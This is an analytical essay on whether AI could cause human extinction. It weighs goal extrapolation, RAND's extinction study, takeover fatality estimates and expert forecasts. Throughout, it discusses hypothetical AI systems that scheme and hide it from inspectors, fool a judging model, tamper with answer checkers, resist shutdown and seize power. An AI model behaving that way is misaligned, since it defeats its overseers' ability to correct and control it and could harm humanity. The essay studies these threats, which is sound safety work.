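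This is the best part of Byrnes's case, but a test of success needn't involve the wider world. For example, the models could keep the proofs that a proof checker accepts, and money or allies wouldn't help them. Byrnes is happy for ruthless systems to play chess or design chips. The danger is greater when success means making profits or curing a disease, because resources and freedom from interruption help with those. He is probably right that developers won't stop at proof checkers, since AI that could make profits or cure diseases unaided would be enormously valuable.

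Another commenter gave better than even odds that a model's good character would survive. People often interpret new experiences through values they already hold, and developers could include character training in every round of learning. The original human text makes up a shrinking share of all training as rounds accumulate, but if character training is a twentieth of each round, its share of the total approaches a twentieth. Byrnes doubted that character training would keep working. A model that describes itself as honest tends to behave honestly because human writers who promise honesty are usually honest. There is less reason to expect this as the model's weights drift further from those it learned from human writing. Developers could use a separate judge with fixed standards, but he expected that a powerful learner would find ways to fool it.

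A commenter also objected that humans learn from consequences, have built a civilisation, and mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and attributes the lack of ruthlessness to evolved social instincts. He thinks there is probably a way to give AI something similar, and is looking for it himself. Consequentialism therefore doesn't have to be ruthless, and much of his argument depends on the assumption, expressed as "by default", that nobody finds the method in time.

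Ruthlessness might also be a poor strategy. One commenter argued that people are good at judging each other, so anyone who exploited friends whenever it seemed safe would soon have fewer friends, and that AIs of equal ability could judge one another the same way during training. Byrnes replied that pretending is easy for someone who doesn't mind lying, and that a ruthless AI could copy any honest strategy that worked. His reply assumes that nobody can inspect the AI's thoughts. If developers could, he expects that they would find scheming and that training against it would teach the AI to hide it better.

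When this commenter asked Byrnes how he knew there were only two routes to great achievements, he mentioned conventional programming, which he doesn't think will lead to superintelligence, and said he would have heard of any other promising approach. That is a reasonable basis for a bet, but it doesn't prove there are only two routes. Byrnes also accepts that a superintelligence that wasn't ruthless might still kill everyone, and that language models carry some existential risk. He claims that extinction is the expected result only for ruthless consequentialism.

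### What the other routes need to reach extinction

An argument that avoids the premise about goals may still need it to support the extinction conclusion. In the table, the first three columns of needs show what each argument requires of the machine to support that conclusion, and the last column shows the outcome it probably supports if those requirements aren't met.

| Route | Machine objective | Persistence against resistance | Competence in new situations | Endpoint without these |
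|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart failure in one system | Needed: a score it keeps trying to raise | Needed, or its owners switch it off | Needed, since it can't rehearse defeating humanity | Conventional harm |
| Many small failures | Needed: poor measures or a desire for influence | Needed, to block reform and repair | Needed for a sudden takeover, hardly at all for a slow loss of control | Recoverable catastrophe, or possibly permanent disempowerment through competition |
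| Imitation | Needed: a character with a lasting destructive purpose | Needed, across many copies and attempts at correction | Needed, though fiction may describe the situation | Conventional harm |
| Misuse by a small group | Not needed: the attackers supply the aim | Not needed if the weapon spreads by itself | Some, to develop a new weapon | Recoverable catastrophe, at least with known weapons |
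| Misuse to seize power | Not needed: the ruler supplies the aim | Needed, on the ruler's behalf | Needed, though people can correct mistakes | Dictatorship that people may later overthrow |

The arguments from Goodhart failure and imitation end up relying fully on the premise they were meant to avoid, so they are useful additions to the classic argument but poor replacements for it. The argument from many small failures can do without the premise for longer, but it too needs the premise once Christiano's influence-seekers exploit a collapse.

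Misuse is the exception. Someone could use an AI with no goals of its own to help make a self-spreading organism such as mirror life, which would have no goals either. If such an organism is possible, systems without goals can threaten extinction too. Defenders of the classic argument can reply that this danger depends on an unsettled question in biology and on someone being willing to release the organism, so extinction still wouldn't be the default outcome.

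A machine that does have goals might not cause extinction either. The forum essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives two reasons for a victorious AI to kill people: it can use the matter and energy in the biosphere, and people left alone might build a rival superintelligence. A commenter on the essay put the chance that a takeover would kill billions closer to 50 than 99 per cent, and guessed that killing humans would increase the AI's resources by at most a billionth. The classic argument's premise about goals leads first to a loss of control, so that argument also needs further support to reach extinction.

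### Having a goal and extrapolating it

The classic argument requires a system that both has a goal and extrapolates it to new situations. A system can have a goal without extrapolating it. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to checkmate, but its goal applies only to the game. A system can also apply its skills in new situations without carrying over a goal, if it gets a new goal from each instruction.

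Byrnes argues mainly that superintelligence will have goals, but his sealed-box example also suggests how a system could become very dangerous with little goal extrapolation. If the AI never stops learning, it is still trained on the same test of success in each new situation, and that training renews its goal. The goal doesn't have to persist in unfamiliar conditions, because they become familiar as the AI works in them.

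Continual learning doesn't cover the takeover itself, which an AI would have to plan by predicting the results of actions it has never tried. One commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that a planner judges its plans by its own model of the world, and a long search tends to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. An AI might therefore attempt a takeover that it wrongly predicts will succeed. This is a better objection than the claim that networks produce junk in unfamiliar conditions, because it explains why a very capable system might fail at this point. However, the same weakness would undermine ordinary long projects, so developers have a strong reason to fix it.

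### Whether novelty can be avoided

Defenders of the classic argument can also say that no useful AI stays within familiar conditions, so it makes no sense to look for a danger that arises within them. Balestriero and colleagues argue that new examples almost never fall inside the convex hull of the old ones, which seems to support this view.

This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its edge. The outermost 5 per cent of the radius contains about 10 per cent of the area of a disc, but 99.4 per cent of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. Two random points in such a ball are almost certainly close to the surface and roughly at right angles from the centre, so their midpoint is only about 71 per cent of the way out. Averages of more points tend to lie deeper still. A new point will also be close to the surface, and averages of the old points hardly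 ever get that far out unless there are astronomically many of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), a paper on training networks to cope with changed conditions, notes that extrapolation is therefore necessary even when the test data come from the training distribution.

This refutes the claim that networks work only inside the convex hull of their raw data. But it doesn't help the classic argument, because a spam filter with enough inputs extrapolates in this sense whenever it sorts a message, and it poses no threat. The classic argument is about situations unlike those in training, whereas under this definition even another message from the same stream counts as new. Balestriero and colleagues themselves concluded that the definition may be a poor indicator of how well a network generalises. Critics can also keep the substance of their objection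 by restating it in terms of distance, since Bonnasse-Gahot found that networks do better on examples close to their training data.

A stronger argument comes from scientific research. Suppose people ask an AI to cure a disease that nobody knows how to cure. They can describe the result but not the steps, so the AI has to get around obstacles nobody foresaw and learn as it goes. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, to do some of their calculations. Supervisors can't direct all this learning without slowing the AI to their own pace. The work therefore changes the AI's knowledge, abilities and options, and takes it outside its training, however broad that was.

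Learning could also expose a goal that training had left hidden. For example, developers might train an AI on puzzles and penalise it for tampering with the program that checks its answers. They hope it will become averse to tampering, but it might instead acquire a false belief that tampering never works. Both would produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that keeps learning may eventually correct the belief and start tampering.

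The argument from science answers the interpolation objection's doubt about competence, but not its narrower doubt about goals. An AI scientist might apply its methods to new kinds of problems and still take its aims from the people who assign its work. The puzzle example shows how a different goal could emerge, but not that it would. The argument therefore leaves the question about goals open, though it does show that the question will arise in practice.

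Anyone who argues, without extrapolating goals, that AI could end humanity under familiar conditions also has to explain how a system powerful enough to do that could remain in those conditions.

### How human-like safe motives need to be

If novelty is unavoidable, safety also depends on extrapolation, because an AI's restraint has to carry over into new conditions along with its skills. In an essay reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how closely an AI's motives must resemble human ones for its restraint to carry over. He was about to start a job at Anthropic but wrote only for himself. He accepts that AI built with current methods may have strange drives, and that optimising the world very hard for slightly wrong values would leave it nearly worthless to people. But he doesn't think developers need to build an AI whose values they would trust to guide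 such extreme optimisation.

Carlsmith wants AI that follows instructions and rejects options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. These motives apply to actions rather than their results. A person who refuses to lie may refuse to tell one lie now even if that leads to telling five later, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. An AI could likewise pursue a distant result because somebody told it to, without valuing the result for its own sake.

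Carlsmith thinks such motives can tolerate more error, and compares recognising a cat with producing the most cat-like image possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat is good enough for recognising most cats, but a search for the most cat-like image is likely to find the cases where the concept is odd. He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain other cases. The AI might still be honest in every situation that actually arises, just as two honest people can disagree about far-fetched examples. A strange motive implies strange behaviour somewhere, but Carlsmith thinks the book does too little to show that this behaviour will be a grab for power in a situation the AI actually meets.

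Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy. The more goals an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one is open-ended. If each goal had an independent 3 per cent chance of being open-ended, a list of a hundred would include at least one such goal about 95 per cent of the time. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that an AI whose goals were easily satisfied or concerned only the near future might have no interest in controlling everything.

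Carlsmith replies that even an AI with an open-ended goal might not try to take over. It might be averse to the means or to the consequences of failure, and these motives could outweigh a weak desire for more unless takeover were extremely easy, as it might be for a vastly superior AI. Carlsmith is more concerned with earlier systems, which he hopes could help people make later ones safe. He thinks these earlier systems could do a great deal of useful work if they followed instructions about as reliably as current chatbots do.

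Carlsmith also acknowledges several weaknesses in this approach. An AI that won't lie might find a way to take power without lying, and the more routes it has, the less any single prohibition helps. An AI that gives the prohibition too little weight will break it when the prize is large enough, while one that gives it too much may become too cautious to be useful. His argument also offers no reassurance about an AI that behaves well only to win people's trust. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives.

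In new conditions, an AI may keep its skills and persistence but lose its restraint, because training exercises restraint much less in such conditions. Developers directly reward success on long and unfamiliar tasks, but no training run can include a real opportunity to take over the world. The interpolation objection would be reassuring if networks lost their skills and restraint together, since an AI without skills couldn't take over.

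## Whether human extinction needs something that aims at it

If a machine defeated every government on Earth, billions of people would still be alive, and something further would have to kill them. Writers on AI risk often skip this step by treating extinction and other disasters as a single outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI researchers warned publicly in September 2026 that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. One researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the phrase grimly funny and asked which outcomes are similarly bad.

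One possible outcome short of extinction is an unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's sense. Such a dystopia lasts because its victims can't overthrow it, whereas extinction requires that nobody anywhere manages to stay alive and have children. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore call for a separate argument for extinction that explains why attempts to survive and adapt would fail, as well as attempts to intervene.

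### The RAND study

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), of the American think tank RAND, looked for such an argument in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team counted only the death of the whole species, not the collapse of society. They also set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

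RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their conclusions. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They couldn't tell whether a pandemic directed by AI was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. They considered heating the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide a true extinction threat, though they weren't sure what AI would contribute to it.

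So extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but not impossible. An AI would need four things:

1. An objective to cause extinction.
2. Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories.
3. The ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep going without people, because many would still be alive when society collapsed.

Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He thinks somebody might create an AI with all four of these things without meaning to, but that the AI would then cause extinction on purpose.

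The first requirement partly reflects how the team framed the study. They asked whether an AI that tried to exterminate humanity could succeed, which assumes the AI has an objective. Their more important claim is that extinction isn't plausible unless someone or something seeks it. They limit this claim to the three hazards they examined, and it depends on how hard it is to kill the last survivors.

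### From nearly everyone to everyone

Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Even one that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave about 8,000, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

Those 8,000 people would probably live in groups, on islands and in other remote places that the disaster hadn't reached. If they were instead scattered at random, each would have about 17,000 square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, and many would never meet. A community isolated enough to escape one disaster would also have a better than average chance of escaping a second. Two disasters that each killed 99.99 per cent of people would therefore probably leave more than the 80 or so survivors expected if escaping one had no bearing on escaping the other.

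Vermeer and colleagues warn that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next, so the risk of extinction might be high even if enough people were left to rebuild. The evidence on natural disasters is fairly reassuring about this. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural events have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If 5,000 survivors increased by only 0.1 per cent a year, they would take about 14,000 years to reach eight billion. At that annual risk, their chance of dying out from natural causes along the way would be under 2 per cent. The real risk could be much higher in the first few generations, especially if the catastrophe had ruined the soil or the climate.

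ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats combined. After Europeans arrived in the Americas, epidemics killed an estimated 90 per cent of the indigenous population, yet the survivors have tens of millions of descendants.

Records of past wars also suggest that extinction is unlikely, but they are weaker evidence. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits statistical curves to the share of humanity that wars have killed each year. Curves fitted to the deadliest years put the annual chance of extinction at almost zero. Other curves gave very different estimates, with a 95th percentile of 5.02 per cent, which the author considered far too high. Past wars are also a poor guide to one that machines could continue without people, because the people who fought them needed food and wanted to live.

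### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to win. Conquerors seldom kill the whole population of a territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might similarly use manipulation to help it gain control with relatively few deaths, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

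This is a good answer to most of RAND's list. A ruler doesn't have to hide anything from people who can't stop it, and it has time to replace the workers who maintain its machines. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle to an attacker that must act quickly, but they matter much less to a ruler because it can spend a century looking for them.

However, the reply makes the ruler's aims more important. Control makes extinction possible, but the ruler must still want extinction, or something else that leads to it, for as long as it takes. The German occupiers of the Netherlands had power over all its inhabitants, but they murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, whom they had set out to kill, while most other inhabitants survived the war.

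The Observatory therefore assumes a controller with lasting aims. If the controller is a machine, that assumption requires goal extrapolation. A machine whose aims lapsed or changed after the takeover might leave the survivors alone.

The Observatory also objects that RAND studied only three hazards and that a superintelligence could think of others. This is a fair criticism of any claim that people are safe, but it doesn't show that they are in danger, because nobody can estimate how well an unknown method would work.

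### Species that people wiped out without meaning to

Another reply is that extinction often happens without anyone aiming at it. *Facing ai extinction* (2023) argues that humans drove many species to extinction by outcompeting them for resources, and that AI could likewise deprive people of what they need to survive. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) gives the example of the sea mink, which people hunted to extinction without setting out to exterminate it.

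These cases show that a species can die out without anything aiming to exterminate it. Whether the same could happen to humans depends on why there were no survivors. The sea mink lived only along part of the Atlantic coast of North America, so trappers could reach its whole range. They had little reason to stop as it became rare, because they could still sell its fur and could live off other animals. The minks also couldn't work out why they were dying or agree on a response.

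Humans have a much larger range and can understand a threat, but large numbers alone wouldn't save them. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. The pigeons bred in enormous colonies that hunters found easily, and the smaller flocks that remained seem to have bred poorly.

Rats are a better comparison in some ways. Like people, they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, and they have survived centuries of attempts to kill them. People have cleared them from whole islands, but only through deliberate campaigns that pursued the last animals. This fits RAND's view that someone would have to pursue the survivors to cause human extinction.

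But rats also survive because human settlements feed and shelter them. If people covered the planet with something that left rats no food, they would die out. A species is most likely to go extinct when the cause of its decline doesn't weaken as the species becomes rare. A disease can stop spreading when it runs short of hosts, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. But a farmer clearing a forest has the same reason to clear the last hectare however few animals remain there.

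ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that humans are so different from other species that no past extinction is closely comparable. Comparisons with other species therefore can't show how likely human extinction is, but they suggest looking for a process that makes every habitable place uninhabitable and continues when few people are left.

### Extinction as a by-product of industry

The expansion of an AI's industry could cause human extinction without aiming at it. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on the educational site AISafety.info, accepts that an AI might ignore remote communities that posed no threat. The AI might still kill them by covering the Earth's surface with factories and power plants, or by heating the planet with their waste heat. An industry that covered 1 per cent of the land and doubled in size every year would cover all of it in under seven years. *But why would the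 AI kill us?* adds that an AI that captured the Sun's energy for itself would leave the Earth to freeze, even if it had no use for anything on the planet.

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND argued that nobody could heat the planet enough to cause extinction by accident, because they would have to hide the work from human observers. That reasoning doesn't hold for an AI with uncontested power, which would have no need to hide the work. It could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of running its factories.

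Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25 per cent chance that they would cause the death of every human within 300 years. Roughly 15 percentage points come from industrial expansion, 5 from killing during or just after the takeover, and 4 from AIs that actively want people dead. On these rough guesses, most of the extinction risk after a takeover comes from AIs that don't have extinction as an objective.

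Keeping people alive would take few of the AIs' resources, which is why the estimate isn't higher. According to Redwood Research, it would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, so even a very slight concern for people would often be enough to save them, though the AIs might keep them in a shelter while the oceans boiled. *But why would the AI kill us?* assumes an AI with no concern for people, and its author thinks giving an AI even a tiny amount would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. The essay compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented and which survive partly because some people enjoy having them around.

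An AI that competes with other AIs could lose much more by protecting people. One commenter on that essay considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Suppose two equally large AIs double their industry every six months, and one of them pauses for a month to protect people. It will then stay 11 per cent smaller than its rival for as long as both keep growing at that rate, and it could lose a war as a result. Both AIs might prefer to spare people but be unable to trust each other to do so.

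### Extinction without a takeover

A machine economy might starve people without any AI seizing power. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify scenarios in which AI kills all or almost all humans according to whether anyone intended the killing. In their unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights, do nearly all the work and become most of the electorate. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and most of those who remain die of starvation or other effects of the machine economy.

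This story directly challenges RAND's first requirement. No AI in it has human extinction as a goal, though the machines do kill people who revolt. The story also needs little goal extrapolation, since converting each field is much like converting the one before. It builds on the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and adds a cause of death.

Markets have failed to feed hungry people before. During the famine of the 1840s, Ireland exported food while many of its people couldn't afford to eat, and about one in eight died. Others survived by emigrating, and relief kept many more alive even though it was late and inadequate. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people would have nowhere to emigrate to, and no government would depend on their votes or labour.

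But the story ends with most, not all, of the remaining people dead. The rest would die only if the machines took or poisoned all the land where anyone could grow food, including places too steep or dark for profitable solar panels. The machines might take it all if their economy kept growing until even poor land was worth taking, or pollution from that economy might poison the land first. If growth levelled off earlier, some people could survive on what was left.

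Critch and Tsimerman also describe a war in which governments program drones to retaliate automatically whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. Each response provokes another, and the machines keep fighting as the people they were defending die. The governments intended the drones to kill, but not to kill everyone. Here too, the war kills almost all humans, and something would have to make the machines attack the survivors for humanity to go extinct.

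### Which routes meet RAND's requirements

An objective to cause extinction therefore matters more while people can still fight back. Once they can't, indifference could be enough, provided the machines can run without human workers and keep expanding.

In cases of misuse, the objective can come directly from a person who wants everyone dead. But according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, even the cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to spare its several thousand members. Vermeer thinks about that many people could revive the species. Human attackers could also do much of the persuading and hiding themselves. The fourth requirement is harder for them to meet without machines that could finish the killing on their own or something that spreads by itself, as mirror life might.

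A Goodhart failure doesn't normally make an AI system aim at human extinction, since few scores that a company would choose go up when its customers die. Extinction could still be a by-product, but only after the system had escaped human control.

A model might occasionally acquire the goal of human extinction through imitation, as in Amodei's example of a model that decides humanity deserves to die. But hardly any of the people a model learns from have wanted everyone dead, which is part of Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe.

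Many small failures wouldn't supply an objective of human extinction either, but Critch and Tsimerman's starvation scenario shows how they might cause extinction without one. In that scenario, machines already control physical production and no longer need human workers. They also don't need to hide what is happening, because the people who can see it can no longer prevent it.

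## Who owes what proof, and how much probability each route carries

Suppose a defender of the classic argument puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 50 per cent, mainly because she expects machines to carry unintended goals into new situations. A critic persuades her that they probably won't. She answers that her estimate stays at 50 per cent because terrorists could still use AI to make a plague, and the critic can't rule this out.

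This is burden-shifting, which means keeping the confidence that came from one argument while defending a different one, and asking critics to disprove the second. People can do this in good faith, and her worry about plagues may be sound. But she has given no reason to think that plagues make extinction as likely as hostile machines seemed to make it.

Two similar-looking moves are legitimate. She could add plagues to her total as an independent route with its own probability. If hostile machines accounted for 49 percentage points of her 50 per cent estimate and plagues for one, giving up the machine route would leave her at 1 per cent. Or she could openly weaken her conclusion, saying she no longer expects extinction but still fears a disaster that kills hundreds of millions. Critics could ask for evidence of that too, but they couldn't accuse her of hiding the change.

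Critics can also shift the burden of proof by refuting the premise about goals and concluding that AI is safe. Refuting that premise defeats one argument for danger but doesn't show that AI is safe.

### Evidence for each step

Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to a permanent loss into steps: an AI process has harmful effects in the world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. They want a separate argument for each step, and they point out that severe disruption is a weaker claim than extinction. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, is good evidence that AI agents can do unauthorised harm outside a test, but people stopped those agents, so it is no evidence that attempts to stop them would fail.

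They are particularly strict about permanence. A society that hasn't recovered after a century may still recover later, and a low estimated chance of recovery doesn't make a collapse irreversible. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain what would prevent recovery.

Their accounting can be written as

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E without C)

where C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and E is a permanent outcome of the kind under discussion. The last term covers losses that no such catastrophe accompanies, such as a gradual and peaceful disempowerment. For extinction that term is zero, since the death of everyone is itself a catastrophe. The estimate then depends on how likely catastrophes are and how often they kill everyone.

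### The case for assuming little

Some writers think arguments with many steps are the problem. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* argues that the case for extinction usually assumes far too much, often without saying so. Its own argument has two premises: AI will probably change every aspect of life faster than anything in human history, and people find it hard to steer rapid change with precision when powerful groups want different things. It concludes that the result could be extremely bad for people.

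This argument survives nearly every objection to the classic one. It doesn't mention goals, so doubts about goal extrapolation don't affect it. But it includes no claim about how likely extinction is, and discussion of exact probabilities is treated as a distraction. AI Impacts includes a similar argument, based on large impacts, in its list of ten, and replies that electricity generation also has enormous effects, but power companies aren't considered an existential risk for that reason.

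*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* makes the related point that it isn't extraordinary to say AI could be harmful, so the claim doesn't need extraordinary proof. Forecasters agree that harm is plausible. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Human extinction would be about 160 million times as deadly as an event that killed 50 people, and unlike lethal accidents it has no precedent. The claim that AI could be harmful therefore carries a lighter burden of proof than the extinction conclusion, and an argument with few assumptions can meet it.

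Having many arguments doesn't necessarily strengthen the case either. AI Impacts warns in a footnote to its list of ten arguments that they often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. For instance, the arguments about competent machines with the wrong goals and about a "second species" could describe the same takeover. A reader who gave each argument 5 per cent and added up the probabilities would count some disasters more than once.

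### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this table are invented. A catastrophe here is a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Route | Chance of catastrophe | Share ending in extinction | Chance of extinction | Chance of extinction if the share were 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic argument | 10% | 50% | 5% | – |
| Flawed measures | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Imitation | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
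| Misuse | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3% |

The three substitutes together imply about a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 10 per cent for the classic argument. But they add only about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of extinction, compared with 5 from the classic argument. A defender who drops the classic argument and relies on the substitutes should therefore cut her estimate of extinction by more than nine-tenths, though she still has good reason to fear a catastrophe.

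If 30 per cent of the substitutes' catastrophes ended in extinction, they would add about 7.5 percentage points to her extinction estimate. She could then drop the classic argument without lowering the estimate, as she could with any share of at least 20 per cent. So whether the substitutes preserve the old conclusion depends mainly on how likely each kind of catastrophe is to kill everyone. Evidence that AI can cause catastrophes doesn't establish that probability.

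Adding the three routes' probabilities gives 7.5 per cent, which slightly overstates the total if more than one catastrophe can happen. If the routes are independent, the total is 7.3 per cent. Overlap would lower it more, to about 3 per cent if all three routes describe the same disaster.

The example gives critics only limited support, because few objections reduce a probability to zero. If doubts about goal extrapolation cut the chance of catastrophe on the classic route from 10 per cent to 1, that route would still contribute 0.5 per cent, more than all three substitutes at the lower shares. The classic route may therefore still account for most of the extinction risk estimated by someone who is unsure about goal extrapolation but doesn't reject it.

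The conditional figure can also mislead anyone who uses it to judge a safety measure. In the first version of the example, about 15 per cent of catastrophes end in extinction. If better safeguards prevented every catastrophe from the three substitutes, that share would rise to 50 per cent, even though the world would be safer. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect, which arises because preventing some catastrophes changes the mix of those that remain.

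### Forecasts that separate the endpoints

Popular estimates seldom help with the conditional figure. People in the field often quote their "p(doom)", but Axios reports that some use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. Participants made their forecasts from June to October 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. They wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts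 for 2100. The last column is the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens, according to superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |

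The shares are rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. But the gap between AI and the two kinds of weapon is large. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

The AI questions covered every route, including takeover by hostile machines. A plague that terrorists designed with AI's help would spread like any other engineered plague, so the share for pathogens is a better guide to that kind of misuse than the share for AI. This supports figures of 1 or 2 per cent for misuse, unless AI helps somebody make something much worse, such as mirror life. The participants' reasons also suggest that hostile machines account for much of the difference between the two shares. Those who thought AI might have an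 incentive to cause catastrophe or extinction described systems pursuing their own aims, for example by striking first to avoid being shut down.

There are several reasons not to lean heavily on these numbers:

- The forecasts stopped a month before the release of ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent on the assumption that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6.
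- The superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers gave AI a 1.82 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.088 per cent chance of causing extinction. That lowers the share from 18 per cent to about 5, but there were only 16 of them.
- The wording of a question can matter enormously. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader pointed out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among the participants, but that was a guess.

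The institute's 2026 survey is more recent, but its published highlights include no forecast of extinction. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Applying the tournament's shares for AI to the 10 per cent gives an extinction risk of about 2 per cent. Applying its shares for nuclear weapons and pathogens gives between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. Experts who agree about the chance of catastrophe could therefore disagree more than tenfold about the chance of extinction, depending on what kind of catastrophe they expect.

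The same survey also bears on the misuse of AI by rulers. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This is alarming, but the experts weren't asked whether the change would be permanent.

### Surveys that merge them

Other surveys combine extinction with disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2. An audience at a Harvard event on the subject later gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on a very similar question, which mostly shows how much the results depend on who is asked. These surveys don't separate the two outcomes, so a researcher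 who was sure that humans would survive but be permanently and severely disempowered could answer 100 per cent.

Definitions can also leave out outcomes that worry people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12 per cent. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an economic or population collapse lasting at least a million years, so a large, prosperous population ruled by machines forever would have counted as survival.

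Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated AI control and human extinction separately by looking at past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. The expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the probability of human extinction. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough, and choosing which events to compare takes a lot of judgment.

Even people who assume a machine takeover disagree about what would follow. Redwood Research expected about half of all people to die and put the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. Both figures depend heavily on whether the AIs would care about people at all. Redwood assumed an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, so the motive would save people in roughly 70 per cent of cases. One commenter put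 the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would reduce the 70 per cent to about 10. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because humans would fight back. The 50 per cent in the invented example is therefore well within the range of serious opinion, but it is no better established than the other figures.

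### Asking sceptics for a survival story

Some philosophers shift the burden of proof openly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, think critics find it too easy to dismiss each story of destruction as speculative. They ask how humanity would survive instead, and find four ways:

1. Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
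3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

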